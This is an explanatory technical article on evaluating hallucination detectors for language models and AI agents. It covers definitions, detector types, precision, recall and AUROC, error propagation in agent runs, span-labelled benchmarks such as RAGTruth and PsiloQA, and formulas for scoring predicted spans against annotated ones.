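# Evaluating hallucination detectors: span metrics, latency and reliability in AI agents

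## What a hallucination detector does and what an evaluation has to settle

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write fluent text whether or not evidence supports it. A hallucination is content in a model's output that the designated evidence does not support. When the model works inside an environment, such as a file system or a web page, the state of that environment serves as the evidence. A hallucination detector is a program or model that flags such content, either in a finished output or while the model is still writing it. Developers use detectors to warn readers about doubtful passages and, increasingly, to stop an AI agent before it acts on something false.

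The term "hallucination" first became common in machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers then applied it to summaries, to factual errors in general and finally to the actions of agents. Its meaning changed each time, which is one reason published detector scores are so hard to compare.

### Hallucination relative to named evidence

Suppose a user gives a model a short history of a bridge. According to the document, the bridge opened in 1932 and closed for repairs in 1978. The model answers, "The bridge opened in 1937 and closed for repairs in 1978." The opening year is wrong, but the rest of the answer matches the document.

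"1937" is a hallucination relative to the document. If the document contains a misprint and the bridge really did open in 1937, the answer is true but the document still doesn't support it. In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks define and measure hallucination, Belikova and Rykov (2026) call agreement with a provided source faithfulness and agreement with world knowledge factuality. An output can have one without the other, so an annotator has to specify the evidence to check "1937" against before labeling it.

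If the answer had named the bridge's engineer and the document had not, the document would neither support nor contradict the claim. Researchers disagree about whether such a claim is a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) requires any definition to specify a reference world that fixes what is true, a view that fixes how much of that world the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Under this framework, an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false, and a claim that nobody can evaluate counts as unknown. The annotators of RAGTruth, a widely used set of model answers with marked errors, counted baseless additions as hallucinations. A detector that flags the engineer's name because it is missing from the document is therefore right under the RAGTruth rule and wrong under the stricter one.

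The conflict policy matters just as much. Liu, Gangal and colleagues imagine a model whose context says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but which replies that a fictional character has no real address. A summarization researcher would mark the reply as a hallucination, but a researcher in open-domain question answering would not.

Papers also differ in how they use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". In the common usage, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one goes beyond it. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) uses "intrinsic" for errors that come from the model's own knowledge and "extrinsic" for any failure to stay with the provided context. The wrong opening date would therefore be intrinsic in the common usage but extrinsic in *LettuceDetect*.

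For agents, the definition excludes many failures. If an agent sees a page correctly but clicks the wrong button, it has made a planning error, and a hallucination detector that doesn't flag it hasn't missed a hallucination. An agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has none is hallucinating, because its action assumes something false about the page.

### What detectors read and what they return

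Many detectors work on text alone, comparing the answer with the evidence. A token classifier labels each token, the word or word fragment that language models process as a unit. LettuceDetect takes the document, the question and the answer, and returns the probability that each token of the answer is hallucinated. It then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a span, a continuous stretch of text. For the bridge answer, the ideal output is the span "1937".

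A generative span extractor is a language model fine-tuned to write out the unsupported passages in an answer. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), which runs seven detection methods on the same data, includes two such extractors, one of them a Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth. An extractor of this kind returns a string such as "1937" without its position, so the evaluator still has to find the string in the answer, and the match is ambiguous if the string occurs twice.

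Sentence-level checkers give coarser results. The model trained in *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) takes a document and one sentence and returns a score, which a threshold turns into "supported" or "unsupported". Given several documents, it passes a sentence if any one of them supports it. The bridge answer is a single sentence, so the whole answer fails, including the correct repair date.

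An LLM judge is a general language model prompted, without further training, to detect hallucinations. Depending on the prompt, it returns a verdict, a score or a list of spans. Huang and Lane found that GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, marked spans more accurately on all six of their tasks when it reasoned before answering.

Sampling-based methods can work without the document. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) describes SelfCheckGPT as drawing several answers from the same model and measuring how well they agree. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups. If the samples put the opening in 1932, 1937 and 1941, the date looks doubtful. If the model answers 1937 every time, these methods don't flag the date even if it is wrong, which is why Belikova and Rykov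 call consistency only an indirect proxy for factual support.

Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to each token. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that gave every token a hallucination probability as the model wrote it. They trained and tested the probes against facts about the world and did not explicitly target contradictions of a supplied document, so the reported scores don't show how well the probes would do on the bridge answer. Probes need access to a network's internals, though not always those of the model that wrote the text. Gupta and Buscaldi fed one model's output to a second model, and a probe on the second could locate the start of a hallucination at least as well as a probe on the first.

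Deterministic checks suit agents that act on a computer. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for coding agents that parses a proposed command, lists the conditions the command depends on (that a file exists, that a module exports a certain name) and looks each one up in the live environment. The tool uses no language model and returns the exact condition that fails. If it cannot determine whether a condition holds, it lets the command pass. It cannot check the bridge answer, because a file system lookup cannot test a sentence against a document.

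### Precision, recall, F1, threshold and AUROC

Most of these detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector raises a flag. The table shows invented counts for one detector at two thresholds, using 100 answers like the one about the bridge. Of these, 20 contain a hallucination and the other 80 are clean responses, meaning that annotators marked nothing in them.

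| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (hallucinated, flagged) | 15 | 10 |
| False negatives (hallucinated, not flagged) | 5 | 10 |
| False positives (clean, flagged) | 10 | 2 |
| True negatives (clean, not flagged) | 70 | 78 |
| Precision | 0.600 | 0.833 |
| Recall | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| False-positive rate | 0.125 | 0.025 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right: 15 of 25 at the lower threshold. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches: 15 of 20. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags: 10 of 80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

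F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything.

Plain accuracy is a poor substitute. At the lower threshold the detector is right about 85 answers in 100, but a program that never flags anything is right about 80. The comparison gets worse when hallucinations are rarer. In the two *SHAM-Bench* tasks where a model answers from a supplied passage or a data record, about 4% of the words are hallucinated, so a program that never flags anything would be about 96% accurate word by word. F1 ignores true negatives and gives that program zero.

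F1 can hide a large difference in false alarms. The two columns differ by only about 0.04 in F1, but one has five times as many false alarms as the other. When a publication reports only two of precision, recall and F1, the third is worth calculating. Shan and colleagues report a precision of 0.940 and an F1 of 0.817 for their checker, which implies a recall of about 0.72. The checker therefore misses more than a quarter of the hallucinated actions in their test, which fits a design that lets doubtful cases through.

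AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a way to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

AUROC does not reflect prevalence, the share of items that are hallucinated. If the detector stays at its lower threshold, with a recall of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.125, but only 20 answers in 1,000 are hallucinated, it still catches 15 of them. It also flags about 122 of the 980 clean answers, so precision drops from 0.60 to 0.11 while AUROC stays the same. Gupta and Buscaldi had this problem with real data when they tried to find the first token of each hallucinated span. Such tokens made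 up 2.4% of one test set, on which their simplest probe reached an AUROC of 0.900 with a precision of 0.32 and an F1 of 0.35.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is more informative than AUROC. Obeso and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B. It caught 72% of the invented names, dates and other entities while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct ones. The researchers judged this too unreliable for production use.

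### Why an error spreads through an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model in a loop. The model proposes an action, which is one tool call or command. The surrounding software executes it and returns the result, the observation, as text. The model reads the observation and proposes its next action. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop its usual form, in which the model also writes out its reasoning between actions. In their notation the model chooses action *a* at step *t* on the basis of a context

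c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

which holds every earlier observation and action. The complete sequence for one task is the trajectory.

An early mistake stays in that context, and later steps use it. For example, an agent planning maintenance might read the bridge document and wrongly note 1937 as the opening year. It then asks a calculator for the bridge's age in 2026 and gets 89 instead of 94. The calculator has worked correctly, so no error message appears, and the agent bases the schedule on the wrong age. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar real case. An agent mixed up three labelled regions in its first step, passed the error to a Python tool in the parameters, and gave a wrong final answer.

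Longer runs are more likely to fail even if every step is reliable. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake, all *t* steps succeed with probability *p*^*t*. At 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at step 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation only as an illustration, because real agents do correct themselves and their step accuracy is not constant. In the paper's experiments, step accuracy declined over the run. Models had the simple task of keeping a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, with errors planted in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. For agents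 built on such models, the main dangers are the accumulation of errors and the reuse of wrong content.

Some mistakes, such as a command that names a missing file, cause an immediate error, and the agent can try again. Even so, Shan and colleagues found that coding agents needed a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens to recover from such a command, and that in 30.3% of cases they never retried it.

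Finding the source of an error afterwards is hard. Liu, Yang and colleagues asked 13 language models to name the step responsible for a wrong result, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 41.1% of cases. The test set leaves out trajectories on which four LLM judges had all agreed, so it leans towards difficult cases, and newer models may do better. But GPT-5's success rate also fell as trajectories got longer, from 40.3% on those of up to 5 steps to 23.9% on those of 11 or more. This is a good reason to check each action before it runs.

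### The decisions an evaluator faces

An evaluation first has to settle whether the detector should label tokens, spans, sentences, claims, whole responses or agent actions. The choice should depend on how the flags will be used. An editor who wants to correct a wrong date, such as "1937", needs the span, while a filter that withholds bad answers needs only a label for the whole response. An evaluator can merge fine labels into coarse ones but can't recover the position of the wrong date from a label on the whole response.

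The unit of detection limits which benchmarks can be used, and the choice of benchmark determines the definition of hallucination, how errors are obtained and how common they are. Within *SHAM-Bench*, the share of hallucinated words in summaries ranges from 3% in one source dataset to 46.6% in another. The next choice is the score, which for spans also requires deciding how much overlap counts as a match.

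Next, the evaluator has to decide how much the test data should differ from the detector's training data. A test on data from the same source shows how well the detector learned that source, but a buyer usually wants to know how it performs on a different one. The evaluator then has to set the threshold, and should use data with a realistic prevalence of hallucinations, for the reason shown by the example of 1,000 answers above.

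The two remaining decisions for agents are how to account for delay and how to measure the detector's effect on the task. Delay matters most for a blocking check, which must finish before the agent's next action can run. A detector can flag hallucinated actions accurately without helping the agent complete more tasks, either because the agent would have recovered anyway or because it handles the warning badly. Measuring the effect on the task therefore requires comparing runs with and without the detector.

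## Choosing a benchmark with span labels

Each record in a span benchmark holds a question or instruction, the evidence, a model's response, and the start and end of every hallucinated span in that response. The benchmark's builders have to find responses that contain errors and get someone to mark the errors, and both steps affect what a score means.

The errors can be natural, induced or inserted. Natural errors are those a model makes during an ordinary task. Builders induce errors by making them likely, for example by hiding a document the model needs. They insert errors by changing a correct text. Belikova and Rykov call these three types natural, semi-natural and synthetic.

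### Natural errors

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses, one from each of six language models to each of 2,965 prompts. Every prompt came with source material, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from documents that a search has found. The models answered everyday questions from three web passages, described restaurants and bars from Yelp records, and summarized news articles. Two annotators marked each response independently, and a third person reviewed it when they differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans.

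In RAGTruth, 43.1% of responses contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 68.6% for the Yelp descriptions and 29.1% for the answers to questions, and it varied even more between models. GPT-4 hallucinated in 406 of its 2,965 responses and Mistral 7B in 1,953. A detector could therefore beat chance by recognizing Mistral's style, without using the evidence. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also warns that artifacts in RAGTruth may correlate with the labels. Scoring a detector separately on each model's responses is a simple way to check for this.

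RAGTruth counts baseless additions as hallucinations even when they may be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. The annotators also marked cases where a Yelp field was empty and the model wrote "no", for example that a bar has no outdoor seating. Both kinds of span carry an extra tag, so evaluators can remove them and score again if their application tolerates them.

*HalluEntity* (2025) tests agreement with world knowledge. It labels 18,785 entities in 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote. According to Huang and Lane, its builders checked the facts in each biography against Wikipedia and attached each verdict to the entity concerned. The set of biographies is small and comes from one model, so the benchmark is of little use beyond testing detectors on factual recall.

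Some benchmarks contain errors that models made naturally, but in responses that people selected. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a competition dataset with answers from 38 models in 14 languages. The organizers wrote questions about Wikipedia pages, generated several answers to each, and picked one that was fluent, relevant and seemed to contain hallucinations or something else worth annotating. At least three people then marked the fewest characters that an editor would have to change, though they often disagreed about the boundaries. About a third of the words in the English part are hallucinated, but because the answers were selected this way, that figure doesn't show how often models hallucinate in use.

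*FaithBench* (2024) contains summaries of 75 articles, written by ten models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its builders chose the articles whose summaries existing detectors disagreed on most, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Given that selection, it is unsurprising that detectors reached only about 50% accuracy, and the figure is a poor guide to their accuracy on ordinary summaries. FaithBench also has two labels for grey areas, "questionable" and "benign". An evaluator has to decide whether each counts as a hallucination before computing F1, and should publish the decision.

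### Two accounts of FAVABench

Two papers from October 2026 disagree about where the errors in FAVABench came from. Huang and Lane describe it as a set of model responses with human annotations, while Belikova and Rykov list it among synthetic benchmarks and say its builders injected the errors.

The benchmark's paper, *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024), supports Huang and Lane. The researchers sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models and collected 600 responses. Twenty students marked the false or unverifiable spans and labelled each by type, with two students annotating each response. Depending on the model, between 59.8% and 70.2% of the responses contained at least one hallucination, and none of these errors had been inserted deliberately.

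The inserted errors are in a separate dataset from the same paper. Mishra and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 add errors to correct passages, which gave them 35,074 examples for training their detector, FAVA. The mix-up may have started in the PsiloQA paper, *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025), which Belikova also co-wrote. One of its tables lists FAVABench as automatic and synthetic, though the text describes it as human-annotated.

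FAVABench therefore belongs with the natural benchmarks, but published scores on it may come from different subsets. Rykov and colleagues list 902 test items, while Huang and Lane kept 266 after processing.

### Induced errors

PsiloQA is much larger than these benchmarks because it was written and labelled almost entirely automatically. Rykov and colleagues took random Wikipedia passages in 14 languages and had GPT-4o write questions and correct answers for each. They then put the questions to 24 other models without showing them the passage. Models often get hard factual questions wrong when they answer from memory, so this produced many errors without anyone having to specify them. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the correct one and the passage, and marked the words that didn't agree.

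After filtering, the dataset has 63,792 training examples and 2,897 test examples. About 80% of the examples contain a hallucination, and most of those have exactly one hallucinated span. Labelling with GPT-4o reportedly cost $535, compared with a rough estimate of $3,000 for labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

To check the labels, three people annotated 100 English test examples. Agreement was measured by IoU, the amount of text both annotators marked divided by the amount either marked. IoU averaged 76.8% between pairs of people and was 71.0% between GPT-4o and the three people's combined marks. That is reasonable agreement for English, but the check didn't cover the other 13 languages.

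PsiloQA's main limitation is that its models answered without seeing the source passage, whereas a RAG system usually fails by misreading a source or adding to it. In the bridge example, PsiloQA would contain the answer of a model that never saw the document and guessed 1937. A model that read 1932 and wrote 1937 has made a different kind of error, even though the label looks the same. PsiloQA also excludes refusals, so it cannot be used to test whether a detector wrongly flags a model that declines to answer.

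### Inserted errors

Few of these datasets are useful for testing a detector for coding agents, because their evidence is mostly prose. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a benchmark that covers code, tool output and structured documents. The team built it in five steps at KR Labs, the group behind LettuceDetect.

1. The pipeline starts from a correct answer. For code, this comes from SWE-bench, a set of real GitHub issues with the patches that fixed them. The patch becomes the answer, either as a whole function, as the changed lines or as an editing instruction. For tool output, such as a failed test or a search result, a Qwen model writes a short answer from the lines already known to be relevant. For research papers, README files and Wikipedia pages, it writes one from an excerpt.
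2. For code, the pipeline then fills gaps in the evidence. A correct patch may call a function from a file that the detector doesn't see, which would make a real function look as unsupported as an invented one. The pipeline therefore adds the missing definitions from the repository as it stood before the fix, and looks up the functions of outside libraries.
3. A language model proposes a small edit, giving the original string, a false replacement and the type of error. It might replace a method name with a plausible one that does not exist, or change a condition.
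4. A program applies the edit, so it knows exactly which characters changed. If the edit replaces one method name in a long call, the label covers only that name. The program discards edits that cover too much of the answer, edits whose original string it cannot locate uniquely, and "invented" names that already occur in the evidence. About half of the attempted code edits survive.
5. The builders split the data by source. The code examples come from 35 repositories for training, 6 for development and 12 for testing, with no overlap. A detector therefore can't gain from having seen the test repositories in training.

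This produced 74,285 examples: 18,524 of code, 11,365 of tool output and 44,396 of documents. By design, half of them contain a hallucination.

Kovács and colleagues then reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged possible problems, the flagged cases were judged blind in a second round, and the researchers settled the rest by checking the repository. They upheld 41 of 44 disputed hallucinations and dropped the other 3, which matched the original code. They removed 23 examples, leaving 2,015, and relabelled 5 as clean. They also tightened the boundaries of 235 spans. The program can always identify what it replaced, but the replacement can include words that were not wrong.

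The review covered only the code test set. The synthetic labels in the training data and the other new test sets were only checked automatically. If Qwen made a mistake while writing a "correct" answer about tool output, that mistake is labeled as correct in the benchmark. The mix of errors also depends on the instructions given to the editing model, so it may not match the mistakes that coding assistants tend to make. The benchmark tests only final answers, not trajectories, so it cannot show whether a detector would catch a false assumption at step 3 of a run before the agent acts on it at step 4.

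Inserted errors can also be too easy to find. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a detector on each of three benchmarks and tested it on held-out data from the same benchmark. The detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, for which GPT-3.5 had written wrong answers on request, but only 0.671 and 0.663 on two sets of natural errors. HaluEval is also larger, its evidence is shorter and half its answers are hallucinated, which explains some of the gap. Still, the near-perfect score suggests that the detector learned to recognize text written to be wrong. The KR Labs pipeline rejects edits that contain giveaway words such as "incorrect", but this filter can't remove clues that its designers didn't think of.

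### What SHAM-Bench contains

SHAM-Bench, from October 2026, combines six existing human-labeled datasets in one format. They are RAGTruth, FaithBench, FAVABench, HalluEntity, the English part of Mu-SHROOM, and a 2021 dataset known by its first author's name, Zhou. The benchmark has 6,461 examples and covers six tasks: answering questions with a source, answering questions without one, writing from data records, writing biographies, summarizing, and translating.

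| Part of SHAM-Bench | Examples | Hallucinated words | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions | 875 | 4.1% | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B |
| RAGTruth, data records | 900 | 4.0% | the same |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 900 | 3.0% | the same |
| FaithBench, summaries | 745 | 15.4% | ten models, including GPT-4o |
| FAVABench, questions | 261 | 14.2% | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
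| Mu-SHROOM, questions | 154 | 32.6% | open-weight chat models |
| HalluEntity, biographies | 152 | 22.7% | GPT-3.5 |
| Zhou, summaries | 1,995 | 46.6% | systems from before large language models |
| Zhou, translations | 479 | 13.6% | systems from before large language models |

The two Zhou parts, which make up 38% of the examples, come from small summarization and translation systems. Huang and Lane acknowledge that these systems' errors differ greatly from those of modern models. Another 41% comes from RAGTruth, whose responses date from 2023. All six datasets had appeared by 2025, so SHAM-Bench contains nothing written by a 2026 model. RAGTruth's large share also favors detectors trained on RAGTruth.

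The overall score is the unweighted average of the six task scores. The 152 biographies therefore count as much as the 3,640 summaries, and a few unusual biographies can shift the overall score. The scores for each dataset are a better basis for comparing two detectors.

The FAVABench, HalluEntity and Mu-SHROOM examples had no attached source for a detector to read, so Huang and Lane had GPT-5 retrieve one, but the original annotators had worked from other material. If the retrieved text omits a true fact, a detector that correctly reports the fact as unsupported will lose points.

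SHAM-Bench relies so heavily on RAGTruth because there are few alternatives. *CORTEX* (2026) calls RAGTruth the only public RAG benchmark with human labels fine enough to score individual tokens. For a second test set, the paper uses HalluRAG, where GPT-4o labelled whole sentences, and treats every token in a sentence labelled as hallucinated as an error. If the bridge answer were in that set, "closed for repairs in 1978" would count as hallucinated along with "1937", so a detector that correctly flagged only the wrong year would get low recall.

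### How far to trust the labels

Even human labels contain many errors. Huang and Lane compared 10,066 annotated spans with the output of GPT-5-mini, used as an LLM judge. The judge marked at least part of 7,542 spans and missed 2,524 entirely. They asked GPT-5.4 to explain the misses, and it attributed 64% of them to labelling errors, which would be about 1,600 spans, or 16% of all annotated spans.

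This figure is a rough indication at best. No person checked GPT-5.4's verdicts, and the model may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model. The category was also broad, covering spans that the source supports, reasonable inferences, duplicates and stray sentence fragments. A strict annotator would defend some of those labels, especially those on inferences.

That analysis covered only labels that shouldn't be there, and re-annotations of RAGTruth have found far more that are missing. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGTruth++, in which two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the responses and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. To test their own detector, Yu and colleagues then re-annotated 2,675 responses themselves and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels had. The tenfold increase in RAGTruth++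 probably reflects a stricter standard as well as overlooked errors, but even the smaller increase is enough to change results.

Missing labels make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose the bridge answer also got the repair date wrong, but the annotator marked only "1937". A detector that flags both dates gets a precision of 0.5, though both flags are correct. Missing labels also distort the false-positive rate, because some responses counted as clean contain hallucinations. An evaluator should read a sample of the apparent false alarms, or score the detector on the re-annotated data, before concluding that it raises too many on RAGTruth.

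Labels written by a language model also favor detectors that make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues measured this on their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, using an LLM judge with a few worked examples in its prompt. The judge's F1 was 0.692 against human labels and 0.929 against labels from an LLM judge, although those labels were only 74.9% accurate. The systematic mistakes in those labels raised F1 by 0.24 because the tested judge agreed with them. Flipping 15% of the human labels at random instead lowered F1 to 0.613.

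The same risk applies to extensions of RAGTruth. *LEMON* (2026) adds responses from three newer models, with spans marked by Qwen2.5-32B. The paper reports that Qwen's most common mistake was flagging too much, mainly in answers to questions and descriptions of data. A detector that also flags too much would score too high on these labels. Anyone who uses model-written labels should at least choose a labelling model from a different family than the detector and have people check a sample.

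### Seven criteria for a benchmark

In a paper presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed seven criteria for judging a hallucination benchmark. The errors should be natural, and people should have verified the test labels. The tasks should involve long evidence, because people find errors hardest to spot there. The benchmark should cover both contradictions and unsupported additions, and include several models and several subject areas. It should also supply training labels with realistic mistakes, so that developers can see how imperfect training data affects a detector.

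None of the 23 existing benchmarks examined met all seven criteria, but RAGTruth fails only the one on imperfect training labels, which matters more for training a detector than for testing one. The criteria don't cover the unit of labelling, though the paper mentions fine-grained labels as a possible addition.

TRIVIA+ meets all seven criteria but labels whole sentences rather than spans. It has 3,224 answers from three models to questions from five existing datasets. To find more errors, the researchers kept questions where one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. As a result, 35% of the answers contain hallucinations, more than a random sample would. Up to six annotators labelled each sentence, because a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time after training.

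The advantage of TRIVIA+ is its long evidence, which averages 9,300 characters and runs to 94,000. The passages in the question-answering part of RAGTruth average 1,300 characters and never exceed 2,800. Every detector the researchers tested did worse when the evidence was longer than 5,000 characters. A good score on RAGTruth's questions is therefore only a weak sign that a detector will work in a system that reads long reports. TRIVIA+ is a sensible second test even for a span detector, once the detector's spans are converted to sentence labels.

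The table covers all of these benchmarks. Its prevalence column gives a share of either responses or words, and the two can differ widely for the same data.

| Benchmark | Unit | Evidence | Origin of errors | Annotators | Prevalence | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | span | passages, data records, news | natural | two people, a third for large differences | 43.1% of responses; 3–4% of words in the SHAM-Bench parts | RAG with short sources, preferably with corrected labels |
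| HalluEntity | entity | Wikipedia | natural | fact checks, verified by hand | 22.7% of words | factual recall in biographies |
| FAVABench | span, with error type | web documents | natural | two students | 60–70% of responses; 14.2% of words | open questions and types of error |
| FaithBench | span, with grey areas | source article | natural, difficult cases selected | people | 15.4% of words | a stress test for summaries |
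| Mu-SHROOM | characters | Wikipedia | natural, likely errors selected | at least three people | 32.6% of words in English | finding exact errors in several languages |
| PsiloQA | span | Wikipedia passage | induced | GPT-4o; people checked 100 examples | about 80% of responses | training, and tests in many languages |
| KR Labs | characters, with error type | code, tool output, documents | inserted | program; authors and Claude reviewed the code test set | 50% of responses, by design | final answers of coding assistants |
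| SHAM-Bench | span | mixed, partly retrieved later | natural, partly from old systems | people, under differing rules | 10.8% of words | comparing one detector across tasks |
| TRIVIA+ | sentence | long passages | natural, likely errors selected | up to six people | 35% of responses | RAG with long sources |

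## Scoring predicted spans against annotated spans

A detector and an annotator can mark the same error but choose different start and end points. In the bridge answer, one annotator might mark "1937", another "in 1937" and a third "opened in 1937". The evaluator needs a formula that determines how much such differences lower the score, and a method for combining the scores of hundreds of responses into one number. The choice of method can change the result more than the choice of formula.

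### The formulas

Let G be the set of characters the annotator marked in a response, P the set the detector marked, and |G| the number of characters in G.

Exact span F1 gives credit only for a predicted span that starts and ends exactly where an annotated span does:

Exact span F1 = 2 × exact matches / (predicted spans + annotated spans)

Character F1 ignores the division into spans and compares the marked characters. Precision is |P ∩ G| / |P| and recall is |P ∩ G| / |G|, where P ∩ G holds the characters that both marked. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

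Character F1 = 2 × |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

IoU divides the same overlap by P ∪ G, the characters that at least one of them marked:

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov proposed in October 2026, depends on containment:

P_cov = predicted spans lying wholly inside an annotated span / all predicted spans

R_cov = annotated spans containing at least one whole predicted span / all annotated spans

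Span Coverage F1 = 2 × P_cov × R_cov / (P_cov + R_cov)

Suppose the annotated span covers 20 characters, from character 21 to character 40. Detector A marks characters 25 to 34, the middle of the error. Detector B marks characters 11 to 50, the whole error plus ten characters on either side.

| | Detector A (25–34) | Detector B (11–50) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10/10 = 1.00 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| Recall | 10/20 = 0.50 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
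| Character F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 10/20 = 0.50 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| Exact span F1 | 0 | 0 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1 | 0 |

The two detectors get equal scores on character F1 and IoU, and both get 0 on exact span F1. On Span Coverage F1, A gets 1 and B gets 0. Other rules would rank B higher. Belikova and Rykov adapted one of them, DetEval, from text detection in images to character spans. It accepts a one-to-one match if the prediction covers at least 80% of the annotated span and at least 40% of the prediction is correct. Under that rule, B gets 1 and A gets 0.

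Which of these verdicts is right depends on how the detector's output is used. If software deletes whatever the detector flags, A leaves ten wrong characters in the text and B removes twenty correct ones. If an editor reads the flagged passage and rewrites it, either span is good enough.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) rejected exact matching as too severe because its own annotators often disagreed about exact boundaries. It also avoided token-level scoring, which gives long spans more weight than short ones. It instead defined recall as the average share of each annotated span that the detector covered, and precision as the average share of each predicted span that the annotators had marked. If a response contains errors of 4 and 100 characters and the detector finds only the short one, recall is 0.50 by this method and 0.04 by counting characters.

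Many papers apply the character formula to tokens or words. In SHAM-Bench, Huang and Lane count a token as hallucinated if a marked span touches any part of it. This can raise the score when an error is shorter than a token. Under Mu-SHROOM's rule of minimal marks, a strict annotator could mark only the "7" in "1937". A detector that marks the whole year would get a character F1 of 0.40, but a token F1 of 1 if the tokenizer treats the year as one token.

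### How far annotators disagree about boundaries

Mu-SHROOM is useful for studying annotator agreement because its organizers kept every annotator's marks. Vázquez and colleagues took all the characters that anyone had marked in a response and measured agreement as the average share of them that each annotator marked. Agreement was 0.49 on the English test set, 0.51 on Spanish, 0.58 on Chinese, and between 0.71 and 0.87 on the other eleven languages. Part of the gap arises because English, Spanish and Chinese had more annotators, and each additional annotator can add characters that nobody else marked, lowering the average. When the organizers recomputed agreement with smaller groups of annotators, it rose, but not enough to explain the whole gap.

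Belikova and Rykov used the English test set to see how the choice of score interacts with this disagreement. It has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marks, or about eleven annotators per answer. They compared annotators in pairs and found 6,280 pairs in which both had marked spans but the spans differed. In 1,403 of these (22.3%), both had marked the same number of separate spans and one person's spans lay inside the other's, as with "1937" and "in 1937".

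They then treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored that person's marks on an answer against two references built from the remaining annotators' marks. The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of the remaining annotators marked, and the union contains every character that any of them marked. The table shows the scores averaged over answers, along with three further tests.

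| Score | Against the majority | Against the union | Nested inside the union | Partial overlap | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.664 | 0.057 |
| IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.551 | 0.031 |
| DetEval, adapted | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.406 | 0.014 |
| CLEval, adapted | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.605 | 0.650 | 0.057 |
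| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.347 | 1.000 |

CLEval is another method from text detection. It counts covered characters and subtracts a little when a detector splits one error into several pieces or merges several errors into one. Its scores are close to character F1.

The first column alone rules out exact span F1 as a main score. A person who read the same answer under the same instructions gets only 0.288 against the other annotators, so a detector's low score would be weak evidence about its quality.

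Span Coverage F1 rises from 0.410 to 0.750 when the reference widens from majority spans to union spans, while all the other scores fall. Most of this rise follows from the definition. Every majority span lies inside some union span, so predictions that counted as contained before still count, and more are added. The perfect score in the nested column also follows from the definition, because Belikova and Rykov selected its 376 cases for having the removed marks inside the union. These results are therefore not evidence that a score should tolerate such differences. The tolerance is also narrow, since nested pairs make up less than a quarter of the disagreements. Where two people's marks only partly overlap, Span Coverage F1 gives a lower score than character F1, at 0.347 against 0.664.

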